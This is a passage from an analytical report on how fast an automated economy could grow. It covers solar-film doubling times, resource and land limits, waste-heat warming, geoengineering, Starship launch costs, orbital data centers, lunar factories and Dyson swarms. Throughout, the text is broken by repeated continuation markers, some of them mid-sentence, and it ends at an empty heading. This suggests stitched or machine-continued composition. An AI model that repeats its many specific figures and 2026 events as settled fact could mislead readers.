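1/g = 10.4 + 154 × g

where g is the growth rate per day. The first term is the payback time without factories, and the second is what the factories add. The solution is about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in building factories and processing materials raise that to 16 days. If the factories were as heavily equipped as today's, the system would double in about a month, before counting delays.

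Nobody has built such a system, and several parts of it don't exist at scale. Panels with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but no company makes them in bulk. One of the battery's catalysts has run for only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last most of a year. Binder also used Claude to estimate how light each factory could be. But even if the true doubling time were ten times longer than estimated, it would still be only about five months.

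The two-week figure covers only the power system. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might hold growth back more, because they have longer supply chains and he can't work out their minimum cost from physics in the same way. If chip production takes a year to double, cheap solar film won't make the whole economy double in two weeks.

### From 18 terawatts to 6,000

People use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, counting all fuels. Binder estimates that his panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land. That is 333 times current use, or 8.4 doublings.

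| Doubling time | To 100 terawatts | To 1,000 terawatts | To 6,000 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5 weeks | 12 weeks | 17 weeks |
| One year | 2.5 years | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| Two years | 5 years | 12 years | 17 years |

These times assume that growth starts at full speed, without the slow first doubling that Binder expects. They also start from total energy use, most of which comes from oil, coal and gas. Solar panels supply only around 0.3 terawatts on average, so a solar industry that grew at these rates from its present size would need about six more doublings. Existing power plants could shorten that wait by powering the first panel factories.

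### Minerals and fuels

Some materials would run short early. The table compares the amounts needed for one generation of Binder's system with known reserves, which are the deposits that companies can mine profitably today.

| Element | Main use in the design | Reserves run out at about | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | Perovskite | 60 terawatts | Perovskites without cesium |
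| Iodine | Perovskite | 70 terawatts | Extraction from seawater, at higher cost |
| Tin | Perovskite and contact layers | 490 terawatts | None suggested |
| Nickel | Batteries | 540 terawatts | Metal-rich nodules on the seabed |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 terawatts | Aluminum |

Binder rounds these to about 100 terawatts for cesium and iodine and about 1,000 for tin. He expects copper to run short only once panels cover most of the land, but that would require miners to find much more of it. Covering all the land would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than five times known reserves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the world has 5 to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits.

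Reserves usually grow when prices rise, because poorer ore becomes worth mining. Mined copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. This decline can't continue indefinitely, because below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites an estimate that extracting them would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminum have no such barrier. Aluminum can also replace copper in most wiring, since an aluminum cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much.

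Forethought guesses that resources won't limit growth, because shortages of materials have never stopped it before. This argument is reasonable for cesium, since a different panel might not need it, but weaker for an economy that doubles every two weeks. A new mine usually takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, and even if robots cut that to one year, demand would double 26 times before the mine opened.

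The one-year lifetime would also be a problem after growth stops, because replacing the panels would take about 250 million tonnes of new lead-containing film every year at 100 terawatts, and about 15 billion tonnes at 6,000 terawatts. Owners would have to recycle nearly all of it or switch to longer-lasting panels.

Fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first, since a gas plant needs far less equipment than solar panels with the same output. Oil would run short first. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building the factories, roads and machines of an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but its carbon dioxide emissions would rule it out. Burning enough coal for 100 terawatts would release about 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly eight times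 what all fossil fuels release now. Climate scientists usually estimate about 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, so the Earth would warm by more than a tenth of a degree every year.

### Land

Binder's panels deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At that rate, supplying the world's current energy use of 18 terawatts would take an area about the size of Sweden, and 100 terawatts would take a little over a quarter of the Sahara. A thousand terawatts would need 25 million square kilometres, close to the total area of the world's bare desert, rock and sand.

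Beyond that, panels would have to replace farms, grassland and forests. The film lies flat on the ground, so nothing could grow under it. Reaching 6,000 terawatts would leave no land for food, cities or wild animals, and the figure assumes that Antarctica and Norway are as sunny as a good solar site, so it is useful only as an upper limit. Floating panels could add area, but they would have to survive waves and would shade the sea below.

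The practical limit for solar power on land is therefore probably below 1,000 terawatts for a society that wants to keep its farms and forests. That is less than six doublings from today's energy use.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, though this hardly matters today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates that this heat adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But waste heat grows with energy use, even if the energy is carbon-free.

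Their formula for power from fuels such as uranium, coal or gas is

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, in the same units. Spread over the whole planet, 6,000 terawatts of heat is 11.8 watts per square metre, which would warm it by about 3.5°C. A nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so 6,000 terawatts of nuclear electricity would cause about 10°C of warming.

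Solar power adds less heat because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that the darker panel absorbs and the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfect, black panel would add at most 30% as much heat as a fuel supplying the same power. Real panels add more heat for the same power because they waste most of the light and so have to cover more ground. Suppose Binder's panels reflect 10% of the light, compared with 20% for grassland and 35% for bright desert. Each square metre then delivers 40 watts of power and adds 20 watts of heat on grassland or 50 in the desert.

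| Electricity supplied | Warming from nuclear power | Warming from solar power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts | 0.2°C | Under 0.1°C |
| 1,000 terawatts | 1.8°C | 0.3–0.7°C |
| 6,000 terawatts | 10°C | 2–4°C |

The warming figures in the table are probably too low, because the formula leaves out the extra water vapour that a warmer atmosphere holds, which traps more heat. The formula would give about 1.1°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, while climate scientists expect around 3°C. The true warming from waste heat could therefore be two or three times what the table shows.

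According to Balbi and Lingam, rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and with about 42°C of warming the planet could start losing its oceans to space. By their formula, waste heat would cause 6°C of warming after about nine doublings of today's energy use and 42°C after about twelve. Nine doublings would take about three centuries at 2% growth a year, or nine years if energy use doubled every year.

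Forethought says world energy use has room to rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Heat makes even a 1,000-fold rise doubtful on Earth, since producing the resulting 18,000 terawatts from nuclear fuel would warm the planet by about 10°C, even if no energy were lost in making electricity. A 10,000-fold rise would bring energy use to slightly more than all the sunlight that strikes the planet.

### Reflecting sunlight

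A civilisation that overheated its planet might try to cool it through deliberate climate control, the other planet-scale technology that often appears in these scenarios. Such control would be useful long before waste heat became a problem. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* cites a United Nations forecast that warming could peak at 2.2°C to 3.6°C this century.

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulfate particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo demonstrated the basic effect. It released about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two, until the particles fell out. An artificial programme would therefore have to keep replacing its particles. If it stopped suddenly, the warming it had offset would return within years.

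Scientists know much less about the side effects, such as changes in monsoons. Gruener (2026) points out in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of research, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out three phases of research before any monitored cooling begins. The phases would cost about $370 million to $1.4 billion in total and take 10 to 22 years if run one after another. AGI could improve the models quickly, but researchers would still have to release particles and watch them spread around the world.

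That costs little for something that could change the planet's temperature, and the method needs no new physics. Getting countries to agree is harder. They would have to settle who sets the temperature and who compensates a country whose rains fail afterwards, whether or not the particles caused it. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue such technologies for strategic advantage, while the rules lag behind. Supporters of a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement want countries to renounce the method. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) offers policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 to test their arrangements before they have to decide.

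The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that, despite common fears, a reckless country or billionaire is unlikely to gain control of the climate by starting geoengineering alone. This outcome might become more likely if automated factories made fleets of aircraft cheap for everyone.

Cancelling the heat of planet-scale industry would pose greater technical obstacles. Offsetting 6,000 terawatts of waste heat would mean turning away about 5% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, roughly three times the reduction needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Sulfate also works less well in large amounts, because the particles clump together and fall sooner. Reducing sunlight would also reduce solar power, as Balbi and Lingam note.

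### The argument for leaving the planet

Balbi and Lingam see three main possibilities for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing: it destroys itself, it stops growing, or it moves some of its industry into space. Moving industry helps because the Earth has a fixed surface from which to radiate heat, while machines in orbit or on the Moon can radiate theirs straight into space. They also don't compete with farms for land. The industry that uses the energy has to move too, because if satellites collected extra sunlight and beamed the power down, that energy would still end up as heat on Earth.

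This is a good argument about where very large industry would have to go, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to go there soon. Binder thinks a roughly tenfold rise in output would let everyone live like a wealthy American, and the Earth has room for that. If energy use also rose tenfold, to 180 terawatts, solar panels covering about half the area of the Sahara could supply it, and the waste heat would warm the Earth by perhaps a tenth of a degree by the simple formula. Only owners who wanted to keep doubling output well beyond that would reach the Earth's limits.

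## Launch costs, orbital data centers and industry on the Moon

Any industry that leaves the Earth has to start with equipment from the ground, so the cost of reaching orbit limits how much can go. That cost depends mostly on how often each rocket flies:

cost per kilogram = (vehicle cost / number of flights + preparation and propellant) / payload

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) applies this to Starship, the giant, fully reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. The paper assumes that the lower stage (the booster) costs $60 million and the upper stage (the ship) costs $30 million.

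| Use of the rocket | Vehicle cost per flight | Preparation and propellant | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages fly once | $90 million | $5 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| Booster flies 10 times, ship once | $36 million | $5 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| Both fly 10 times | $9 million | $5 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| Both fly 25 times | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
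| Both fly 100 times | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

Reusable stages carry less payload because they have to save propellant for landing. Propellant costs about $900,000 per launch and ground operations perhaps $1.1 million, so the minimum launch cost is about $13 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 today.

Most of the saving comes from the first few reuses. Going from one flight to ten cuts the cost by $382 per kilogram, and going from ten to 25 cuts it by only $42 more. After that, repairs matter more than the number of flights a rocket lasts, as they did for the space shuttle. If preparing Starship for each flight cost $30 million instead of $5 million, launching on a rocket that lasts ten flights would cost $260 per kilogram, more than in the scenario where SpaceX discards the ship after every flight.

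These are also SpaceX's own costs, and customers may pay far more. Nandlall's *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* puts the price of a Falcon 9 launch at about $2,700 to $3,000 per kilogram, still that high after years of reusing boosters. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only provider of cheap heavy launches for several years, which would give it little reason to lower its prices to match its costs.

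### Starship's record

Forethought counted 11 Starship flights in its report, and SpaceX had not yet recovered a ship from any of them. Four more flights followed in 2026. The first flight of a new version, V3, took place on 22 May (Wall 2026, *SpaceX will launch Starship, the world's largest rocket, on critical Flight 13*). In September, Starship reached orbit for the first time and stayed up for three hours.

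The next flight, in November, lasted 22.5 hours and released 26 Starlink satellites. Two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the ship when it returned, as Boyle (2026) reports in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*. The booster came down in the sea after a fuel-system alarm, but SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights.

No ship has flown twice. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* that Flight 16, expected in December, will use two new vehicles, and that the first launch from Florida may have to wait until February. SpaceX has shown that it can recover each stage, but the $93 figure also depends on a heat shield that survives ten re-entries without expensive repairs. Elon Musk has called that shield the "biggest remaining problem". Falcon boosters, which SpaceX typically reuses about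 15 times, are a poor guide to reusing the ship because they never reach orbital speed and heat up much less on their return.

### The case for computing in orbit

Computing is the most likely reason to buy launches on a large scale. An orbital data center would put AI chips on satellites, power them with sunlight and send the results to Earth.

The main attraction of orbital data centers is energy. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so its panels receive about 1,360 watts per square metre for 95% of the time and it needs hardly any batteries. A panel at a good site on the ground gets about 1,000 watts per square metre in full sun, but night, clouds and low sun reduce the average to about 30% of that. The same panel therefore produces about 4.3 times as much energy in orbit, within Forethought's range of three to five. Forethought calculates that solar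 power in orbit becomes cheaper than off-grid solar power on the ground once launch costs less than about $250 per kilogram.

Cooling is harder because there is no air to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate its heat, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of the radiating surface's absolute temperature. A panel at 20°C that radiates from both faces emits about 770 watts per square metre. After subtracting the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, Forethought gets a net 633 watts. One reader noticed that the calculation undercounted the Earth's heat and got 522 watts instead. The Forethought report's main author accepted the physics and estimated that the correction would add about 1% to the total cost.

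Cooling is therefore possible, but it requires lightweight radiators. The International Space Station's radiators reject about 13 watts per kilogram, while Forethought assumes 175 to 360. Nobody has flown radiators that light at this scale. With radiators like the station's, a gigawatt would cost $3.5 billion more, even at a launch price of $100 per kilogram.

Failed chips are a larger expense. Technicians replace them on the ground but not in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing power fails each year, based on one of Meta's clusters on the ground, so about 62% (0.91^5) is left after five years. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware except chips.

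The table gives Forethought's total costs for one gigawatt of computing over five years. Chips cost $25.6 billion in every scenario.

| Scenario | Total | Everything except chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with large batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, off-grid solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
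| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

At a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, orbital data centers are about 5% cheaper than the cheapest option on the ground, and at $50 they are 18% cheaper. Launch costs don't explain all of the savings, because the two scenarios also assume equipment that is 17% and 54% lighter, respectively, than on the ground.

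### Why orbit may stay more expensive

Modest errors in the cost estimates could erase a 5% advantage. One reader cited a study that puts cooling on the ground at about $0.7 billion per gigawatt, compared with Forethought's $2.5 to $3 billion. Applying the full difference would cancel the saving at a launch cost of $100 per kilogram. Another reader thought Forethought's budget for the rest of the satellite, such as thrusters and laser links, was about a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge today.

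The same reader objected to the five-year accounting, because a data center on the ground can sell its old chips or keep running them for as long as they are useful, while the satellite has to come down. Other corrections favor orbit. Solar power on the ground varies with the seasons, and 80 hours of battery storage for 100 gigawatts would take years of the world's current battery production.

The consulting firm BCG estimates that computing in orbit would currently cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground, and about 1.5 times as much in a decade. Much of the disagreement with Forethought comes from launch costs. BCG's ten-year estimate assumes that launch costs fall by 67%, to about $500 per kilogram, although BCG says elsewhere that they may reach $100. In Forethought's model, even at $250 per kilogram, orbit is 31% more expensive than the cheapest ground option. When BCG assumes that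 Starship works fully and few satellites fail, it estimates that orbit would cost 10% to 20% more than the ground.

BCG still expects orbital data centers to take 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, because some customers would pay more, for example to process government data without sending it through another country. According to both analyses, orbital data centers will run finished AI models more easily than they train new ones, since training needs very fast links between thousands of chips. A large population of AI workers would mostly need finished models, so this limit matters less to AGI forecasts than it first seems.

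Nandlall's most original objection is that the best orbit has little room. With satellites 50 kilometres apart, the dawn-dusk band would hold 8,000 to 10,000 of them, or about one gigawatt at 120 kilowatts each. Spacing them 10 kilometres apart would allow about ten gigawatts, no more than a few of the largest data center campuses on the ground. But this limits only the number of satellites, so making each one ten times as powerful would raise total power tenfold if they could keep the same spacing. Satellites could also use other orbits, where they would spend more time in the dark.

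If AGI produced robots that could replace chips in orbit, they would remove much of the 38% penalty, but they would also make data centers on the ground cheaper. O'Neill's orbital power stations would face the same problem.

### How fast orbital computing could grow

Even if orbital computing becomes cheaper, launching enough of it will take time. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX has 18 Starships by 2031, and each needs six days between flights. That allows 18 × 365/6 = 1,095 launches that year, enough to put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. For comparison, forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030.

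The fast scenario has more than 10,000 launches in a single year, probably 2028, and up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030. That launch rate is about 27 a day, from a rocket that has made 15 test flights since 2023. A reader objected that the schedule leaves no room for development setbacks or even bad weather. Forethought's dates assume that no transformative AI arrives. Even if it did, AI engineers would still have to wait for ships to fly and return before they knew how well the repairs had worked.

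The satellites' weight is also very uncertain. The slow scenario implies about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt if every flight carries 150 tonnes. SpaceX's figures for AI1, the data center satellite it unveiled in June 2026, imply only 14,000 tonnes per gigawatt. At that weight, the slow scenario's launches would carry nearly 12 gigawatts, though Nandlall considers SpaceX's claim very aggressive.

Permits are a tighter limit for now. US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, enough for roughly half a gigawatt of orbital data centers by Forethought's estimate. Forethought thinks the government will probably raise the limit, and argues that orbital operators benefit from dealing with only a few federal agencies. One reader argued that permitting instead favors data centers on the ground, because their builders can choose among many countries, while SpaceX can realistically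 get a launch licence in only one.

### Plans and prototypes

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In early 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, to approve up to a million data center satellites. The FCC agreed in late November. The network, called Starmind, would consist of satellites 70 to 75 metres across, orbiting 500 to 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). At 120 kilowatts each, a million of them would provide 120 gigawatts, less than 1% of the 18 terawatts of power people use today.

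The licence commits SpaceX to little in the near term. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the first deadline is 25 November 2033 and that SpaceX still owes the FCC a debris plan for orbits above 600 kilometres. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) adds that SpaceX didn't have to post a bond, and expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC in the case.

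Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027. The start-up Starcloud has applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites. It raised $250 million in August 2026 but may struggle to book launches once SpaceX retires Falcon 9 in 2028, according to *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026). Starcloud also wants to send a prototype into lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

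Only small orbital computing systems have flown. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with a single H100 chip in 2025. A Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has 12 working satellites and has run an Alibaba language model on them. SpaceX plans a Texas factory that could make a gigawatt of orbital computing a year by late 2027. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that the company's first orbital computing may also come by 2027.

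### Building with lunar material

Rockets could carry a large industry into orbit. At SpaceX's claimed weight per watt, 18 terawatts of computing would weigh about 250 million tonnes and take 1.7 million Starship flights to launch. At $51 per kilogram, the launches would cost about $13 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual economic output. But every further doubling would double the number of flights, the soot in the upper atmosphere and the weight of worn-out satellites burning up on reentry. An economy that kept doubling in space would need to use materials already there.

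The Moon is the nearest large source of material beyond Earth. Escaping its gravity takes a speed of about 2.4 kilometres per second, compared with 11.2 for Earth, so each kilogram needs about 1/22 of the energy. The Moon also has no air to slow fast-moving cargo near the ground, so a mass driver could launch it without a rocket. A mass driver is a long track lined with electromagnets that switch on one after another to pull a bucket of cargo along it. At the end of the track, the bucket releases the cargo, slows down and returns for the next load.

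The length of a mass driver's track is v²/(2a), where v is the final speed and a is the acceleration. Cargo that can withstand 100 times the Earth's gravity needs a track about 3 kilometres long. Launching each kilogram takes ½v², or about 2.9 megajoules, so a perfectly efficient mass driver using one megawatt could launch about 11,000 tonnes a year. Gerard O'Neill, who wanted mass drivers to supply his space colonies, helped build a small working model in 1977, but nobody has built one on the Moon.

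Lunar soil is rich in oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminum and titanium, which are enough to make structures, wiring and silicon solar cells. It contains very little carbon, and nobody has found good deposits of copper or iodine. Binder's ultralight solar film, which needs plastic and iodine, would therefore be hard to make there. A lunar factory would probably have to use heavier silicon panels. Outside a few places near the poles, it would also have to survive two-week nights.

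### NASA's self-replicating factory

A 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a lunar factory that could make most of another factory, but NASA never built it. The design started with a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Robots would pave a site with melted rock, dig up soil and separate it into useful elements. Other machines would turn those elements into parts and assemble them. The seed would need roughly 2 megawatts of power and produce its own weight in new equipment in about a year.

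The team estimated that the factory could make 90% to 96% of its own parts by weight, a share engineers call "closure". The rest, such as computer chips and precision components, would come from Earth. These parts weigh little but are the hardest to make. A chip factory, for example, needs extremely pure chemicals and machines that only a few companies can build.

Even a small imported share can stop lunar factories from growing exponentially. Suppose 5% of the weight of new equipment has to be imported, and rockets can land 1,000 tonnes of parts a year. The factories can then add at most 20,000 tonnes a year, no matter how many robots they have. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would reach that limit in about eight years and grow linearly from then on. Faster growth would require more landings or a smaller imported share.

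Delivering the seed looks affordable if Starship works. A ship bound for the Moon has to refuel in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet done. Forethought estimates that each flight would cost $14 million if a rocket can be used ten times. If refueling takes 15 tanker flights at that price, and the ship lands 100 tonnes and stays on the Moon, the delivery costs about $250 million, or $2,500 per kilogram. Designing the seed is a much bigger obstacle. No one has run even a small factory on Earth that can mine rock and use it to copy most of its own machinery without human workers.

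Current projects are at an earlier stage. Blue Origin has made solar cells from imitation lunar soil on Earth. The nearest thing to production on another world is a NASA experiment that made about 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. SpaceX has much larger plans. In February 2026, Musk described a "self-growing city" and wrote that lunar factories and a mass driver could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space every year. At AI1's claimed weight, even 500 terawatts would take 7 billion tonnes of satellites a year, nearly four times the world's current annual steel production.

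Suppose a 100-tonne seed landed in 2035, worked at once and doubled every year. The lunar factories would weigh about 100,000 tonnes in 2045 and 3.3 million in 2050. A fleet making 10,000 launches a year could lift the 2050 total from Earth in just over two years, so lunar industry would begin to add mass faster than rockets could lift it only around 2050. Landing 3,200 tonnes in 2035 instead of 100 would bring this forward by five years and cost about $8 billion at $2,500 per kilogram. Landing the imported parts would cost far more, about $400 billion at the same price, because at 95% closure 3.3 million tonnes of factories would include about 160,000 tonnes of parts from Earth.

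## Dyson swarms and interstellar probes

Freeman Dyson came up with the idea behind the Dyson sphere while considering how astronomers could find aliens that don't send radio signals, not as a forecast of human industry. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (Dyson, 1960), he reasoned that a growing civilisation would eventually use all of its star's light and give off the energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect.

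Dyson used our solar system as a model. Industry growing at 1% a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years, and its mass would make a shell two to three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. He added that he wasn't arguing this would happen here. In 2008 he called the sphere "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

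Dyson meant a swarm of separate collectors, not a solid shell. *Dyson Spheres* explains why a solid shell would fail. A star exerts no net gravitational pull on a hollow spherical shell around it, wherever the star is inside, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and after a small push it would drift until it hit the star. The shell would also buckle. A swarm avoids both problems.

### Taking Mercury apart

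The best-known construction plan comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). It assumes that engineers can eventually copy anything found in nature and automate any task that people can do. The plan has five steps:

1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, where sunlight is almost seven times as strong as at the Earth.
2. The panels power mines and mass drivers. A tenth of the energy goes into launching the material, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the rest into refining and losses.
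3. Factories in space turn half of the material into collectors, mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines. Making the collectors and moving them into place takes five years.
4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the mines can work faster. A third of the sunlight they catch ends up as useful power.
5. The cycle repeats until nothing is left of Mercury.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet being dismantled in the last four years. The collectors would weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

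The plan is fast because each collector would take less than three days to generate the energy used to build it. Each square metre would take about 700 megajoules to build and deliver about 3,000 watts. In five years, one square kilometre of collectors could power the construction of another 670 or so square kilometres. Six of these five-year rounds would be enough to surround the Sun.

Energy is therefore not the main limit. The calculation leaves out the mines, refineries and mass drivers, which also have to be built. For production to rise 670-fold every five years, this machinery would have to double about every six months. Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year for an automated economy that uses today's production methods, and that economy would have the advantages of being on Earth, such as roads and a supply of spare parts.

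### Forty-eight doublings

For a simpler estimate, suppose a seed of one billion kilograms (a million tonnes) of machinery keeps doubling until it has used up Mercury. The planet weighs 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, about 330 trillion times as much as the seed. Since 2⁴⁸ is about 280 trillion, this takes roughly 48 doublings.

| Seed | Doublings | At one month each | At four months | At one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
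| 100 tonnes, like NASA's 1980 lunar design | 62 | 5 years | 21 years | 62 years |
| 1 million tonnes | 48 | 4 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| 1 billion tonnes | 38 | 3 years | 13 years | 38 years |

Using up all of Mercury is also a strange goal. Collectors that supplied the 18 terawatts humanity uses today would cover about 6,000 square kilometres and weigh 24 million tonnes. The million-tonne seed would exceed that weight after five doublings. A thousandth of the full swarm would supply seven billion times today's energy use and would be ready about ten doublings before the full swarm. If the collectors were as light as Binder's solar film, the full swarm would need only about a fortieth of Mercury's mass.

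### What the simple sum leaves out

Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about as much energy as the Sun emits in 80 minutes. A swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light could supply this in under six months, even with the losses Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

Heat is probably the most serious physical limit on Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable for dismantling Mercury, though it would only slow the work down. Suppose the mass drivers waste a tenth as much energy as they put into their cargo. If Mercury's whole surface were at 430°C, about as hot as its day side gets, it would need more than 5,000 years to radiate this heat away. Doing so in four years would take radiators with over 1,000 times the planet's surface area. Otherwise the cargo would have to carry the heat away, which would make it several hundred degrees hotter. Armstrong and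 Sandberg mention the problem of cooling the planet's core but don't solve it. Asteroids would be easier to cool because they have more surface for their weight, but the whole asteroid belt weighs less than 1% as much as Mercury.

**Transport.** A direct trip from the Earth to Mercury takes about three and a half months, but spacecraft usually take a slower route to save fuel. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission, left in 2018 and was due to enter orbit around Mercury in late 2026. Delays within the swarm matter more than the trip from Earth because they recur in every cycle. If machinery could double in a month but new equipment took three months to reach its place and start work, the doubling time would be about 2.4 months, and the 48 doublings would take more than nine years instead of four.

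**Missing elements.** Mercury is rich in iron and silicates but has little hydrogen outside the ice in its polar craters. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that builders might have to mine some elements elsewhere. If even a millionth of the swarm's mass had to come from Earth, that would be about 165 trillion tonnes, or more than a trillion Starship loads.

**Collisions.** Armstrong and Sandberg don't consider collisions a major difficulty, because the collectors could correct their own courses. Lacki (2025) shows in *Ground to Dust* that if they stopped doing so, a collector in a full swarm with randomly arranged orbits at the Earth's distance could expect a collision within about two months. The fragments would hit other collectors, and the whole swarm could turn to dust within days. A swarm a thousand times sparser would go about a thousand times longer before its first collisions. Planets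 avoid collisions because their orbits don't cross, but it's much harder to arrange billions of collectors that way. A full swarm would therefore need steering for as long as it existed.

### Launching the probes

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, the completed swarm would power the launch of self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Electromagnetic launchers would accelerate the probes, so they would need to carry fuel only for braking. The table shows how long the launches would use the swarm's entire output, for a payload of either 30 grams or 500 tonnes.

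| Braking engine | Speed, share of light speed | Launch weight with a 30-gram payload | Galaxies in reach | Time, 30-gram payload | Time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The "six hours" in the title thus depends on a 30-gram payload, about the weight of a slice of bread, that can build an industry from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this weight by noting that an acorn can weigh a gram and grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The 500-tonne figure comes from a more conservative 1980 design that would need 500 years to copy itself.

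To reach half the speed of light at 100 times Earth's gravity, the acceleration used earlier for a lunar mass driver, a probe would need a launch track about three times as long as the distance from the Sun to Neptune. Armstrong and Sandberg note that lasers or particle beams could push the probes without a track.

Reaching a nearby star doesn't require a complete Dyson swarm. Launching one 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light would take about as much energy as the world uses in 20 months. But if the probe left in 2045, its first report from the nearest star couldn't reach Earth until about 2058.

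### How much of this exists in 2026

| Assumed technology | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that runs mines and factories without people | Nobody has built AGI |
| Mining and refining on Mercury | No spacecraft has made a soft landing there |
| Machinery that copies itself from raw rock | None, even on Earth |
| Mass drivers | Small models on Earth since 1977 |
| Huge, light mirrors and collectors | Solar sails of about 200 square metres have flown |
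| Beaming power across space | A satellite sent a detectable trace of power to the Earth in 2023 |
| Steering billions of collectors | Operators steer more than 10,000 satellites around the Earth |
| Launchers that reach half the speed of light | The fastest spacecraft reached 0.06%, with help from the Sun's gravity |
| Braking engines | Fission rockets ran on the ground in the 1960s; no fusion rocket exists; physicists have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter |
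| A 30-gram payload that copies itself | Only living things do this |
| Equipment that survives the journey | The Voyager probes have lasted almost 50 years; a trip to another large galaxy would take millions |

A swarm needs everything in the first seven rows, while most of the later rows matter only for the probes. Self-copying machinery is the hardest of the seven, and without it the other six would produce only a few mines and collectors.

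### Would whoever started first win?

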